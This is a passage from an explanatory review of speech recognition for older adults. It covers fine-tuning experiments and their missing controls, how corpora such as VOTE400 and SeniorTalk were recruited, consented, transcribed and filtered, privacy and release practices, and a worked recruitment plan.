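The interview transcripts had no time codes, so the researchers first had to match text to sound. A program cut the recordings at silences, transcribed each piece with the current model and searched the human transcript for the closest passage. If the two versions were at least 90% alike, the researchers kept the piece and trained the model on the human wording. After four rounds, the number of usable pieces had grown from 1,137 to 4,567. This is an efficient way to reuse old interviews, but it discards the speech that the model transcribes least accurately, which may include the least clear older voices.

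The result is also hard to interpret as an effect of age. The speakers included relatives and care staff as well as residents, and half of the interviews were in Limburgish, a regional dialect. Hacking and colleagues don't report holding any interviews out of the training data for the final test. After fine-tuning, the median error rates for residents, relatives and staff were within two points of each other. But they don't give separate figures for each group from before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the gap between residents and staff narrowed.

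In *Enhancing Speech Recognition of Welsh for Older Adults Using Data Augmentation Techniques*, Zhu (2024) fine-tuned a multilingual model on older Welsh speakers, but its error rate fell only from 62.2% to 57.6%. In a preliminary Korean experiment, a recogniser trained on the 400 hours of older people's speech in *VOTE400* did better on older voices than conventional systems.

### What else do the new recordings change?

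Recordings of older speakers may match the test recordings in microphone, room, topic, dialect and transcription style, and a recogniser can learn from all of these as well as from the older voices. In the Dutch interviews, for example, it could learn Limburgish pronunciations and words people use when discussing nursing homes.

To isolate the effect of the speakers' age, researchers need to fine-tune a second copy of the same recogniser, as a control, on the same amount of speech from younger people recorded in the same way. The table gives invented error rates for such an experiment. No speaker appears in both the training and test recordings.

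| Fine-tuned on | Tested on older speakers | Tested on younger speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 30% |
| Older speakers | 20% | 17% |
| Younger speakers | 24% | 14% |

Fine-tuning on older speakers cuts their error rate by 20 points. But fine-tuning on younger speakers cuts it by 16, so only 4 of the 20 points are due to age:

gain due to age = error after tuning on younger speakers − error after tuning on older speakers

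Without the control, a researcher might credit all 20 points to age.

The last column helps check whether the recordings of older speakers were simply clearer or more varied. If they were, the copy trained on them might do better on everyone. It does 3 points worse on younger speakers, so each group benefits from training on people its own age. The age gap falls from 10 points to 3 after fine-tuning on older speakers and stays at 10 after fine-tuning on younger ones.

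Few studies have run anything like this. Chen and Asgari had recordings of the moderators from the same calls but removed that speech. Hacking and colleagues had recordings of relatives and staff talking about the same subject but trained on all the speakers together.

A Portuguese experiment shows why the control matters. In *Improving Speech Recognition through Automatic Selection of Age Group–Specific Acoustic Models*, Hämäläinen, Meinedo and colleagues (2014) started with a Microsoft recogniser trained on several hundred hours of speech by young and middle-aged adults. On read sentences, its error rate was 56.4% for people aged 25–59 and 55.9% for people aged 60 and over. Both rates are high because the researchers used a very simple model of word order. Although there was no age gap to close, retraining on recordings of 778 older people cut the older group's error rate to 48.2%.

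Better-matched recordings could explain that gain, or the older people's test recordings may have been easier in some other way, hiding an age gap. Hämäläinen and colleagues didn't retrain another copy on younger people's recordings, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

Two Japanese corpora allow a more controlled comparison. JNAS has 306 speakers, mostly in their twenties and thirties, and S-JNAS has 301 speakers aged 60 and over, with an average age of 67.6. Both groups read newspaper sentences and sentences chosen to cover the sounds of Japanese, and some of the microphones were the same model. *Improving Speech Recognition for the Elderly* (Fukuda, Nishizaki and colleagues, 2020) compared recognisers trained on each corpus by testing them on recordings from a new collection, whose speakers had an average age of 79. The error rate was 25.5% after training on the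 younger readers and 21.9% after training on the older ones.

That difference of 3.7 points may overstate the effect of age, because the older readers' corpus had 133 hours of speech and the younger readers' only 72. It may also understate the benefit of a close match, since only eight of the S-JNAS speakers were over 80. An earlier study with the same two corpora, *Construction of a Corpus of Elderly Japanese Speech for Analysis and Recognition* (Kitaoka, Iribe and Nishizaki, 2018), found that recognisers did well when the training and test speech came from the same corpus. It also measured speaking rates of about 7.7 short syllable-like units per second in JNAS, 5.4 in S-JNAS and 5.0 in recordings of people with an average age of 77.

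Researchers could run a closer control with existing recordings. *Speaker Adaptation Using Spectro-Temporal Deep Features for Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition* (2022) describes a training set from DementiaBank with 244 older participants and 444 younger investigators. Fine-tuning one copy of a recogniser on each group would keep the recording conditions similar, although the two groups' words would still differ.

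### Testing one group's model on another

The most detailed comparison of this kind uses JASMIN. In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 separately on four groups from the Netherlands, then on all four together, and tested each version on every group. The "native children" group includes teenagers up to 16, and the older speakers are 65 and over. The table gives word error rates.

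| Fine-tuned on | Native children | Non-native children | Non-native adults | Older native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.1% | 38.5% | 42.1% | 28.7% |
| Native children | 5.5% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 23.2% |
| Non-native children | 21.8% | 13.1% | 26.1% | 24.0% |
| Non-native adults | 24.3% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Older native speakers | 23.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% | 9.1% |
| All four groups | 5.0% | 10.9% | 14.0% | 10.0% |

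Fine-tuning on older speakers cut their error rate by 19.6 points. Fine-tuning on any other group cut it by only about 5 points, even though those groups supplied more speech. So about three quarters of the gain depended on using older speakers' recordings. Native children's error rate was 17.6 points higher with the model fine-tuned on older speakers than with the one fine-tuned on native children, so the older speakers' recordings weren't simply better training material in general.

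This is weaker evidence for an effect of age than it looks, because other differences between the speakers could explain it. JASMIN has no young or middle-aged native speakers, so the comparison is with children and people learning Dutch, whose speech differs from older native speakers' in ways that have nothing to do with ageing.

The way the researchers divided the recordings could also create an apparent benefit from matching the ages of training and test speakers. They split each group's data into ten parts and trained ten versions of the model, testing each on a part it had not learned from. They don't say whether all of one person's recordings stayed in the same part. If not, a model could learn a particular woman's voice from some of her recordings and then be tested on others. If several people read the same text, it could learn the text as well. Both would lower the error rate when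 the training and test recordings came from the same group, but not when they came from different groups.

The starting error rate of 28.7% is also surprisingly high. Fuckner and colleagues tested the same version of Whisper on JASMIN's older speakers and found error rates of 8.7% for reading and 19.6% for conversation. They used longer recordings, and the two teams may have treated punctuation and spelling differently when scoring. Some of the improvement could come from the model learning to handle short clips or to follow JASMIN's transcription style.

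Fine-tuning also failed to close the gap between older speakers and native children. The model trained on all four groups reduced errors by 65% for older speakers and 81% for native children. The older speakers' error rate was 2.6 points higher than the children's before fine-tuning and 5 points higher afterwards, when it was twice the children's rate. The children may have improved more partly because their set was the largest.

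### The same model with different older people

A recogniser that has learned how older people speak should also work better on older people outside its training corpus. Van Dijk and colleagues tested this with a version of Whisper that Shekoufandeh and colleagues had fine-tuned on JASMIN's older speakers. They used the ten people's conversations with the health chatbot Welzijn.AI and 200 Common Voice clips of Dutch people aged 60 and over reading aloud. The next table compares their results with the original ones.

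| Test recordings of older people | Whisper large-v2 | Version fine-tuned on older speakers |
|---|---|---|
| JASMIN | 28.7% | 9.1% |
| Conversations with Welzijn.AI | 10% | 14% |
| Common Voice | 4% | 7% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse on both new sets of recordings. Several general multilingual models did better than the fine-tuned one on the chatbot conversations, including Whisper large-v3, with an error rate of 6%, and Mistral's Voxtral, with 9%. A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on general Dutch speech did far worse, with 36%.

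The test used only about 11 minutes of conversation, and its scoring may have favoured some models. Van Dijk and colleagues made the correct transcripts by editing the output of Whisper large-v3, so any mistakes or spelling choices they left in would count in that model's favour. They also didn't standardise numbers, so a model that wrote "eight" where the transcript had "8" would have lost points. These problems could explain part of the 4-point difference between the fine-tuned model and the version of Whisper it came from.

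Still, the fine-tuned model would have needed a large advantage on older voices to repeat its success on JASMIN, and there is no sign of one. Most likely, much of what it learned was specific to JASMIN's speakers, texts or recording conditions. Recordings of older people may still be useful, but nine hours from one corpus did not teach the model to recognise older Dutch people's speech in general.

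### Can a very large corpus make up for a lack of balance?

General models may do well because they learn from so many kinds of speech that a few more older voices hardly matter. *SeniorTalk* offers some support for this. It tested recognisers on conversations between people aged 75–85, before and after fine-tuning on other recordings from the same corpus. The largest Whisper model's character error rate fell from 57.7% to 23.8%, but Paraformer, trained on 60,000 hours of Chinese speech, started at 14.9% and improved only to 14.4%.

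So Paraformer made fewer errors without fine-tuning than Whisper did with it. It also did much better than models trained only on *SeniorTalk*, the best of which had an error rate of 33.3%. For these speakers, training on a large amount of Chinese speech worked far better than training on a small amount of older people's speech.

This doesn't show that more data can replace balanced data. Paraformer's training data aren't public, but *SeniorTalk* suggests that the model did well because the data covered many accents, age groups and speaking styles. If that is right, the data may have included many older people. Whisper was trained on more speech in total, but in many languages. Its starting rate also depends on the choice of clips. Tay and colleagues measured 34.0% for Whisper Large V3 on their selection from the same corpus.

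A larger Whisper model was more accurate than a smaller one only after both were fine-tuned on relevant recordings. Before fine-tuning, the model with 244 million parameters had an error rate of 55.8%, slightly lower than that of the largest model, which has 1.55 billion. After fine-tuning, the largest model's error rate was 23.8%, compared with 28.7% for the smaller one.

The Japanese experiments provide more information about the makeup of the training data, because the researchers knew what each corpus contained. They also trained a recogniser on a third corpus, mainly academic talks and practice speeches. All the error rates in the table are for the same set of older readers.

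| Training recordings | Hours | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly younger adults reading | 72 | 25.5% |
| People aged 60 and over reading | 133 | 21.9% |
| Talks and speeches | 521 | 27.3% |
| All three together | 727 | 14.4% |
| All three, plus readers with an average age of 79 | 748 | 13.2% |

Combining the three corpora cut errors far more than choosing the one with the oldest speakers. Adding 22 hours of speech from even older people then lowered the error rate by another 1.2 points, or 8% in relative terms. People aged 60 and over had already supplied at least 18% of the combined corpus, but it lacked speakers over 80.

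The last gain may come partly from familiar voices. Fukuda and colleagues had trouble finding enough volunteers, so the test speakers had also recorded different sentences for the training set. The gain also varied by region. The error rate fell from 31.0% to 27.8% in Tokushima, where speakers averaged about 85 years old, but rose slightly in Yamagata, from 5.6% to 5.8%. Error rates tended to rise with a speaker's age (correlation 0.59).

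Large general models may already have removed most of the gap for read speech. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 4% on the older Common Voice readers in van Dijk and colleagues' study, the same as its published rate for the whole Dutch test set. The gap may remain larger for unscripted speech, since current systems still had high error rates on Tu and colleagues' YouTube recordings of older people.

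Balancing the training data between groups may not minimize the gap between them. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Whisper model on sets with different shares of women's recordings. Before fine-tuning, its error rate was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. Afterward, the gap between the sexes was 0.1 percentage points with no women's recordings in the set, 1.5 points with 10%, 0.1 points with 60% and 1.9 points with 100%. The set without women produced the smallest gap but not the lowest error rate for either sex. A developer who matched older people's share of the population therefore could not assume that this would minimize the age gap.

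Whether extra recordings help also depends on how older speech differs. Herron and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. A group may pronounce a sound in a consistently different way, which a model can learn from examples. Or the group's pronunciations of the sound may vary more and overlap with other sounds, and more examples won't remove that overlap.

Herron and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to identify individual speech sounds from the internal representations of six speech models. Some classifiers learned from a single group and others from an equal mix of groups, with the same total number of speakers. Training on one group sometimes helped that group, but the same groups almost always did best and worst regardless of the training data. Groups whose sounds were more scattered also had more errors. They conclude that scatter is probably the bigger obstacle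 to fairness.

They compared children with adults under 55, so nobody yet knows whether the same is true of older speakers. It might be, since even after fine-tuning on older Mandarin speakers, Wang and colleagues' recogniser had its highest error rates for people over 85. But that may be because the training set had too few people of that age.

### Do younger speakers lose accuracy?

Adding older speakers to a varied training set seems to do little harm in practice, though in principle it could make recognition worse for other speakers. As the earlier vowel example showed, a change that helps older speakers can make recognition slightly worse for everyone else, and a recogniser trained only on older voices would be a poor choice for a 25-year-old.

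In the Dutch experiment, the model trained on all four groups was at least as accurate for children and non-native adults as the models trained on each of those groups alone. For older speakers, its error rate was slightly higher than that of the model trained only on them (10.0% compared with 9.1%), but the results varied enough between the ten versions that the difference could be due to chance. Even the model fine-tuned only on older speakers was more accurate for the other three groups than Whisper without fine-tuning.

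As Hacking and colleagues added interview data, their model's error rate also fell on general Dutch recordings from Common Voice, from 22.9% to 17.3%. The model had started with only 61 hours of Dutch, so almost any additional Dutch speech might have helped. A recogniser that already transcribes a language well has less room to improve and may become less accurate, as the fine-tuned Whisper's results on Welzijn.AI suggest.

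Developers can avoid the conflict by keeping a separate model for each age group. Hämäläinen and colleagues trained a program to classify speakers by voice as children, younger adults or older adults, and then used the speech model for that group. The program wrongly classified 7.2% of younger adults' utterances as older people's, but the younger adults' error rate stayed almost the same, at 56.3% instead of 56.4%. Older speakers' error rate was 48.9%, close to the 48.2% they would have had if the program had always classified them correctly.

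None of these studies reports a large modern recogniser's error rates for native speakers in their twenties to fifties before and after older people's recordings were added to its training data. A company would need those figures to decide whether to add such recordings to a product that mostly younger people use.

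## How are recordings of older speakers collected well?

Much of the doubt about those fine-tuning experiments comes from the recordings. Some teams had too few volunteers to keep training and test speakers apart, and most had no matching recordings of younger adults. A team planning a new corpus can avoid these problems by deciding early whom to record and what the recordings are for. It is hard to add a missing age group later, or a question that the consent form left out.

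Two corpora illustrate most of the steps. VOTE400, from the Korean research institute ETRI and the company MINDs Lab, contains 300 hours of conversation and 100 hours of read sentences. SeniorTalk, from Nankai University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, contains 55.5 hours of conversation between Mandarin speakers aged 75 to 85.

### Finding speakers

For the conversations in *VOTE400*, the researchers worked with a government centre that supports older people living alone. Social workers already visited these people at home to talk about their health and relieve loneliness. If the person agreed, a smartphone recorded the visit. The researchers collected 873 hours from 3,381 people in 12 regions this way. Nobody had to travel or learn a new program. But the method reaches only people who live alone and accept visits, and someone who depends on a social worker may find it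 hard to say no to being recorded.

For *SeniorTalk*, researchers recruited 202 people from 16 provinces and recorded them in pairs at care facilities. Each person received 330 to 400 yuan, depending on local prices.

Fukuda and colleagues also found most of their Japanese speakers through care facilities. They accepted people who were old enough and well enough to take part, including some with signs of dementia, poor eyesight or dentures. Their 2020 collection had 221 speakers with an average age of 79. NII's *Elderly Adults Read Speech Corpus (EARS)* describes the public corpus that grew out of this work, which has 123 speakers with an average age of 83.

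All these projects recorded far more women than men. Women make up 84% of the speakers in VOTE400's conversations, 72% in EARS and about two thirds in SeniorTalk. Women were easier to recruit for SeniorTalk, probably because they live longer. The shortage of men matters because speech systems made more recognition errors for older men in the Dutch and Mandarin tests.

Projects on cognitive impairment can recruit through clinics. *PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 400 older adults in the UK, 150 with mild cognitive impairment and 50 with dementia. The team recruited them through National Health Service memory clinics and registries of research volunteers. Participants used a web browser on their own devices, which probably favoured people comfortable with computers.

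### Why people join or stay away

Online recruitment is quick and cheap, but it reaches a narrow group. *Recruiting older adult participants through crowdsourcing platforms* (2022) compared Mechanical Turk and Prolific and found that the older people on them were generally healthy, well educated and active users of technology.

*Why would anybody do this?* (Brewer, Morris and Piper, 2016) surveyed 505 Americans aged 60 to 80 about crowd work, in which people do small paid tasks online, such as transcribing audio. About 85% had never heard of it. The 44 people who had tried it were on average two years younger than the rest, had more education and scored higher on internet skills.

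Respondents said money and interesting or stimulating tasks would attract them more than contributing to society or taking part with friends and family. Among those who knew about crowd work but hadn't tried it, some said they hadn't had time or didn't know where to sign up, while others doubted their computer skills, feared a scam or thought the pay too low.

The respondents were already taking surveys for money, so pay may matter less to other older people. Brewer and colleagues also watched and interviewed 14 older people as they tried crowd work. A mix of personal and social rewards seemed to motivate them more than money did, as long as they could use the website and understood what the work was for. This is a good reason to ask people about a task after they have tried it. *Older Adults' Motivation and Engagement with Diverse Crowdsourcing Citizen Science Tasks* (2022) did this with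 33 older adults, who completed eight short tasks at home, two of them with audio.

A recording project can address these worries by telling people who will use the recordings and giving them someone to call. The Speech Accessibility Project, which records American adults with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, also offers practical help. According to CP Resource's *Speech Accessibility Project*, participants record at home with support from mentors and can earn up to $180. Their caregivers can earn up to $90, which makes sense when someone can't take part alone.

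There is less evidence about who drops out partway through. Pahar and colleagues list a high risk of dropout as a weakness of I-CONECT, the project in which isolated older people had repeated online chats. Fukuda and colleagues tried to make taking part less tiring by giving people a few minutes to practise and letting them rest or stop at any time. They also asked each person to read at most about 60 sentences, compared with about 200 in the earlier S-JNAS corpus. Projects should record how many people stop early and when, because those who tire first may also have the weakest voices.

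### Consent and cognitive impairment

PROCESS-2 accepted only people who could understand what they were consenting to and make a decision, and it excluded people whose speech impairment was too severe for them to take part. These rules protect people who can't judge the risks, but they also leave out many of the people whose speech a recogniser is most likely to get wrong. A recogniser that does well on PROCESS-2 could still fail for people with severe dementia.

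Another option is to involve a guardian. The Carolinas Conversations Collection (2011) includes more than 400 interviews with older people who had cognitive impairment, many of whom were interviewed several times. According to its *Security* page, the collection protects the identities of "vulnerable persons and their guardians" who agreed to share their voices. Involving guardians makes it possible to include more people, but the case for restricting access to the recordings is stronger when someone else has weighed the risks for the speaker.

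Fukuda and colleagues recorded only people who agreed after hearing the purpose of the research. In most places, they tested for signs of dementia after the recording session, so a low score didn't exclude anyone. But this also meant they couldn't use the score to identify people who might need more help understanding the consent form. A short conversation beforehand, in which people explain the project in their own words, would work better for that.

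SeniorTalk's consent terms can make it hard to withdraw. Participants can ask for their data to be deleted, but only if this is technically feasible, and a request that invalidates research "may require proportional compensation". The paper doesn't specify who would pay. Participants must opt in before their data is shared with others, yet the terms also allow approval by default if nobody objects within 72 hours. This default is a poor safeguard for participants who may forget the message or need a relative to read it.

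A consent form can also ask separately for permission to record someone and permission to publish their age or dementia score, so that a person who wants to keep a diagnosis private can still be recorded.

### What people say, and where

When speakers read aloud, researchers can choose the words. Fukuda and colleagues used sentences that cover 625 common sequences of two or three Japanese speech sounds, which would be almost impossible to guarantee in a short conversation. They printed the sentences in both ordinary Japanese and a simpler phonetic script. But reading depends on eyesight, and people tend to articulate more carefully when they read.

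Conversation includes the pauses, unfinished sentences and everyday words that a voice assistant has to handle, but it takes longer to transcribe. For SeniorTalk, researchers offered a choice of topics in case participants had memory problems. The conversations cover 58 topics, with leisure, health and retirement among the most common.

PROCESS-2 gave everyone the same tasks but let them choose their own words instead of reading a text aloud. People described a picture and named as many words as they could from a category or starting with a given letter. The tasks are short, however, and the corpus has only about 21 hours of speech.

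A studio gives clean sound, but older people have to travel to it, and it does not sound like their homes. A quiet room in a care home is a reasonable compromise. At most of their sites, Fukuda and colleagues used both a lapel microphone and a desktop one, with a multichannel recorder. With this equipment, a team can record the same sentence at two distances and measure how much the greater distance adds to the error rate.

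Remote recording suits people who live far apart or can't receive visitors. *The Brazilian Portuguese-Russian Corpus (BraPoRus) of older heritage Russian speakers* (2025) describes more than 200 hours of Russian from 43 people in Brazil whose main language is Portuguese. The team started during the COVID-19 pandemic, using Zoom and phone calls. It collected nearly five hours per person, far more than most projects. However, ordinary phone lines remove high frequencies that help distinguish consonants such as "s" and "f".

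*Overview of the Fifth Shared Task on Speech Recognition for Vulnerable Individuals* (Bharathi, Chakravarthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used Tamil speech recorded in markets, shops and hospitals, the opposite extreme from a studio. The competing systems had word error rates of 31.9% to 42.3%. The recordings also include transgender speakers with an average age of 30, so these rates are not for older speakers alone. Without quiet recordings of the same people, we also can't tell how many of the errors came from noise.

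| Corpus and language | Speakers | Ages | Speech and setting | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOTE400 conversations, Korean | 1,170 | Average 79 | Social workers' home visits | 300 |
| VOTE400 sentences, Korean | 104 | 65 and over | Reading from a tablet | 100 |
| SeniorTalk, Mandarin | 202 | 75–85 | Conversations at care facilities | 55.5 |
| S-JNAS, Japanese | 301 | 60–90, average 68 | Reading | 133 |
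| EARS, Japanese | 123 | 70–99, average 83 | Reading at nursing homes | 13 |
| Carolinas, English | Over 600 interviews | 65 and over | Interviews about health | 800+ |
| BraPoRus, Russian | 43 | 60–100 | Interviews, many by Zoom or phone | 200+ |
| Tamil contest, Tamil | Not stated | Averages: men 61, women 59, transgender speakers 30 | Unscripted speech in public places | 7.5 |

The hours for EARS and Carolinas come from a comparison in *SeniorTalk* that contains some mistakes. It lists more than 600 speakers for the Carolinas collection, but that is the number of interviews. It also lists 1,500 speakers for BraPoRus, a figure that *BilingBank BraPoRus Corpus* uses for the whole community of older people in Brazil who still speak this kind of Russian.

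Researchers can collect speech on many subjects from online video without recruiting anyone, as the WildElder corpus shows, but they then have to guess the speakers' ages and can't ask about their health. Recruited speakers can give their ages and answer health questions. They can also read and converse in the same session, as most speakers in the Dutch JASMIN corpus did, which lets researchers compare the same person's read and conversational speech.

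### Writing down what people said

Even read speech needs a careful transcript. The VOTE400 team chose 2,250 sentences for people to read, but the corpus has 7,832 different ones because readers made mistakes or changed the wording slightly. If the researchers had used the original prompts as transcripts, the recogniser would have learned to write words that nobody said. In Fukuda and colleagues' work, trained staff wrote down what each person said, including stutters, fillers and misread words.

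For SeniorTalk, 14 annotators divided the conversations into utterances and corrected a speech recogniser's draft transcripts. They also rated each accent on a four-point scale and marked sounds such as laughter. Other staff then checked the work. Correcting a draft saves time, but an annotator who hears an unclear word may accept the recogniser's plausible guess. This could hide the mistakes that the corpus should reveal.

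The annotators knew their local dialects but came from only six provinces, while the speakers came from 16. None of the annotators was over 47. Annotators who care for very old people, or who come from the same area as the speaker, might understand more of the speech.

Transcription mistakes can change the measured gap in recognition accuracy between older and younger speakers. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) cites research that traced more than 15% of recognition errors to faulty transcripts. If transcripts of older people's speech contain more mistakes than transcripts of younger people's speech, the gap will seem larger than it is.

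A project can check how reliable its transcripts are by having two people transcribe a sample independently, without a machine's draft. Suppose they disagree on 6% of words for speakers over 85 and 2% for speakers in their forties. A gap of 3 or 4 points between the two groups' error rates on that corpus could then come largely from the transcripts. Annotators should also mark words they aren't sure of, so that researchers can leave out those words and still score the rest of the sentence.

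### When quality checks remove the hardest voices

The VOTE400 team recorded 873 hours of conversation but published only 300. It removed every dialogue with sensitive personal information, then cut segments that listeners couldn't understand because of unclear pronunciation or heavy noise. Only 1,170 of the 3,381 participants, about a third, remained in the corpus.

The losses were very uneven. The table gives figures for six of the 12 regions.

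| Region | People recorded | People kept | Hours recorded | Hours kept | Share of hours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulsan | 80 | 58 | 28 | 19.7 | 70% |
| Busan | 242 | 160 | 90 | 55.6 | 62% |
| Seoul | 620 | 251 | 122 | 41.9 | 34% |
| North Gyeongsang | 378 | 98 | 116 | 19.8 | 17% |
| North Chungcheong | 252 | 17 | 92 | 5.6 | 6% |
| South Chungcheong | 317 | 6 | 46 | 1.4 | 3% |

The two Chungcheong provinces supplied 569 people, but only 23 remained, all of them women. The paper doesn't explain the differences between regions. Some regions may have had noisier recordings or more private conversations, or the listeners may have struggled with certain dialects. The paper also doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds of removal, so readers can't tell how many people were removed because their voices were unclear.

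Suppose 20% of the clips in a collection come from people with unclear voices, and checkers reject 60% of these clips and 10% of the rest. Out of every 100 clips, 8 from people with unclear voices and 72 from everyone else remain, so the share from people with unclear voices falls from 20% to 10%.

Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 40% for people with unclear voices and 10% for everyone else. Its true average error rate is 16%, but its rate on the filtered corpus is 13%. In practice the drop would probably be larger, because the clips that survive from the first group are likely to be its clearest. A developer who trained on this corpus would have too few examples of the voices the recogniser handles worst, and tests on it would understate the error rate.

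The checkers did have a good reason to remove this speech. If no listener can tell what someone said, there is no correct transcript to learn from or to score against. But a project has other ways to deal with it:

- The interviewer can ask about unclear words straight after the session, while the speaker still remembers them.
- A relative or care worker who knows the voice can listen before anyone rejects the clip.
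- Speakers can also read a few sentences, so that there is at least some speech from them whose intended words are known.
- Annotators can label speech as unintelligible and keep the recording, even if developers leave it out of training.

Projects should also publish how much speech they removed for each reason, broken down by age and sex. Conversations on a home visit are often about health, so removing whole dialogues for privacy may remove many of the medical words that an assistant for older people needs to recognise. Cutting only the names and private details would keep more of the speech.

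Sometimes the filtering is optional. SeniorTalk removed overlapping speech and noise for its recognition tests, which left 37.8 of the original 55.5 hours. The corpus keeps the full conversations and marks the overlaps, so other researchers can still study them.

### Recording age and health

For SeniorTalk, staff checked identity documents to confirm people's ages, then replaced the names with codes. The VOTE400 paper gives its minimum age as 65 in one place and 75 in another. Users of its conversation recordings can check, because each file name includes the speaker's age.

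Health information is harder to collect but helps to separate healthy ageing from illness. In PROCESS-2, clinicians made the diagnoses without using results from any speech program. The researchers noted any history of stroke, accepted people with hearing loss if they could hear the prompts, and required patients to have a cognitive test within three months of the recording. They didn't collect information about medication. Fukuda and colleagues included people who wore dentures but don't list dentures among the database's speaker details.

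A detailed profile can identify a speaker. In Fukuda and colleagues' Tokushima group, only one woman was aged 95 to 99. Anyone who knows her could recognise her from the age, sex and town listed with a recording. Collectors can prevent this by publishing ages in five-year bands, with a single band for everyone over 95, and giving exact ages only to researchers who sign an agreement.

### Choosing the test speakers

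No speaker should appear in both the training and test sets. For speech recognition, SeniorTalk randomly assigned 162 speakers to training, 20 to a set for adjusting the models and 20 to the final test. But the speakers were recorded in pairs, and the paper doesn't say whether partners stayed in the same set. If they didn't, a recogniser could learn a conversation's topic and room from one partner and then be tested on the other. Keeping both partners in the same set would prevent this.

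The next table gives character error rates for three recognisers trained only on SeniorTalk, broken down by strength of accent.

| Recogniser | All test speech | No accent | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 49.0% | 22.6% | 49.1% | 51.1% | 81.0% |
| Conformer | 34.6% | 21.2% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| E-Branchformer | 33.3% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 35.3% | 64.3% |

Paraformer did far better than any of these. The accent results suggest that regional pronunciation causes many of the errors. But the figures for heavy accents are weak evidence, because all three match a whole number of errors out of 42 characters, which suggests the sample was that small.

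Results by province have the same problem. Paraformer's error rate before fine-tuning was 6.8% for Beijing and 23.9% for Liaoning. The 20 test speakers came from 12 provinces, so some provinces had only one speaker, and the difference could be between individuals rather than provinces.

The researchers also tested other speech programs on the corpus. The best system for working out who spoke when had an error rate of 27.8%. Systems that judged whether two clips came from the same person were wrong about 10% of the time.

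Setting aside a fixed share of speakers for testing, such as 10%, leaves too few test speakers in a corpus of this size. It is better to work out how many are needed to detect a gap of a given size and then recruit enough others for training.

### Privacy, release and datasheets

A voice can identify a person even when the transcript has no names. Speakers in the Carolinas Conversations Collection have aliases, but according to its *Restricted Search* page, real names sometimes remain in the recordings and transcripts. Researchers must sign an agreement to get access and must never publish those names. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues consider it safest to remove private details from both the recording and the transcript. Many projects edit only the transcript, so anyone who listens to the recording can still hear those details.

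Voice cloning is another risk. The SeniorTalk researchers worry that criminals could use the recordings to imitate older people in telephone scams. They therefore share the corpus only with academic researchers whose credentials they have checked, and forbid commercial use. VOTE400 and EARS are also for research only.

These limits are understandable, but they keep the recordings away from the companies that build voice assistants. In the Speech Accessibility Project, by contrast, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft provide the funding, and the University of Illinois protects participants' personal information. Researchers who want their recordings to improve commercial products have to plan for this from the start, because the consent form must allow that use.

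A release also needs good documentation. A datasheet is a standard list of questions that the makers of a data set answer when they publish it. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues reviewed 220 speech data sets and found that fewer than 10% were balanced by gender and age. They propose an "augmented datasheet" with extra questions for speech. These include:

- How many hours did the project collect, how many did it publish, and why do the figures differ?
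- How many speakers and hours are there from each group?
- Did speakers agree to the release of personal information such as disability status?
- How well did the transcribers know the speakers' dialects?
- Did the project remove private details from the transcripts, the sound or both?

A full answer to the first question would have explained why six people remained from South Chungcheong. A common format would also address the inconsistent documentation that Reid and Williams found.

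A datasheet can't balance a corpus, and filling one in is voluntary. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues also warn against demanding equal numbers from every project, because that would penalise people who record rare languages with few available speakers. For those projects, accurately reporting who is missing is more realistic than recording every age group.

### A worked recruitment plan

Suppose a team wants to measure how well recognisers understand older people in a country with five main dialect regions, and to train better recognisers. It chooses four age bands: 65–74, 75–84, 85 and over, and a comparison group aged 30–49. To detect a difference in error rate of 5 percentage points between age bands, it needs about 140 test speakers in each band, assuming error rates vary between people as much as in the earlier sample-size calculation.

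Each band contains ten combinations of sex and region, so the team needs 14 test speakers per combination. It adds 16 more for training. The total is:

4 age bands × 2 sexes × 5 regions × 30 speakers = 1,200 speakers

Of these, 900 are 65 or over. Every age band has 160 training speakers, so the team can fine-tune one copy of a recogniser on each band and measure how much of any improvement is due to age. The test speakers allow the following comparisons.

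| Comparison | Test speakers on each side | Smallest gap it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| One age band with another | 140 | 5 points |
| Men with women in one age band | 70 | 7 points |
| Two regions in one age band | 28 | 11 points |
| Two single combinations, such as northern and southern men over 85 | 14 | 16 points |

It is important to record speakers from every age group in each dialect. In Fukuda and colleagues' collection, the Yamagata speakers were ten men, nine of them aged 70 to 74, so nobody can tell whether dialect or age explains why their error rate was so much lower than that of the older Tokushima speakers.

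If each person talks as long as the average SeniorTalk speaker and reads about 50 sentences, the team will collect roughly 330 hours of conversation and 120 hours of reading. Removing overlaps and noise might leave 225 hours of conversation. If one person in five drops out or withdraws consent, the team has to start with 1,500 people. Paying each person $180 would cost $270,000, and paying caregivers for half of them $90 each would add $67,500. Staff and transcription would cost extra.

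The oldest men will be the hardest people to find. The plan needs 150 men aged 85 or over, but Fukuda and colleagues had only 14 among their 221 speakers. If the team accepted every volunteer and got the same mix, it would have to record about 2,400 people to reach 150. It should therefore set a quota for each group, start with the oldest men, and stop accepting people into full groups. It also needs a separate target for people over 90, because otherwise most people in the oldest band could be 85 or 86.

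## What can be done when recordings are scarce?

A team that can't afford to record 1,200 people can alter the recordings it has to make extra training examples, generate new speech with a synthesiser, or adapt a recogniser to each person as they talk. All three approaches have reduced errors on older people's real speech, but usually by a few percentage points or less. The largest relative reduction comes from one of the weaker tests.

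### Altering existing recordings

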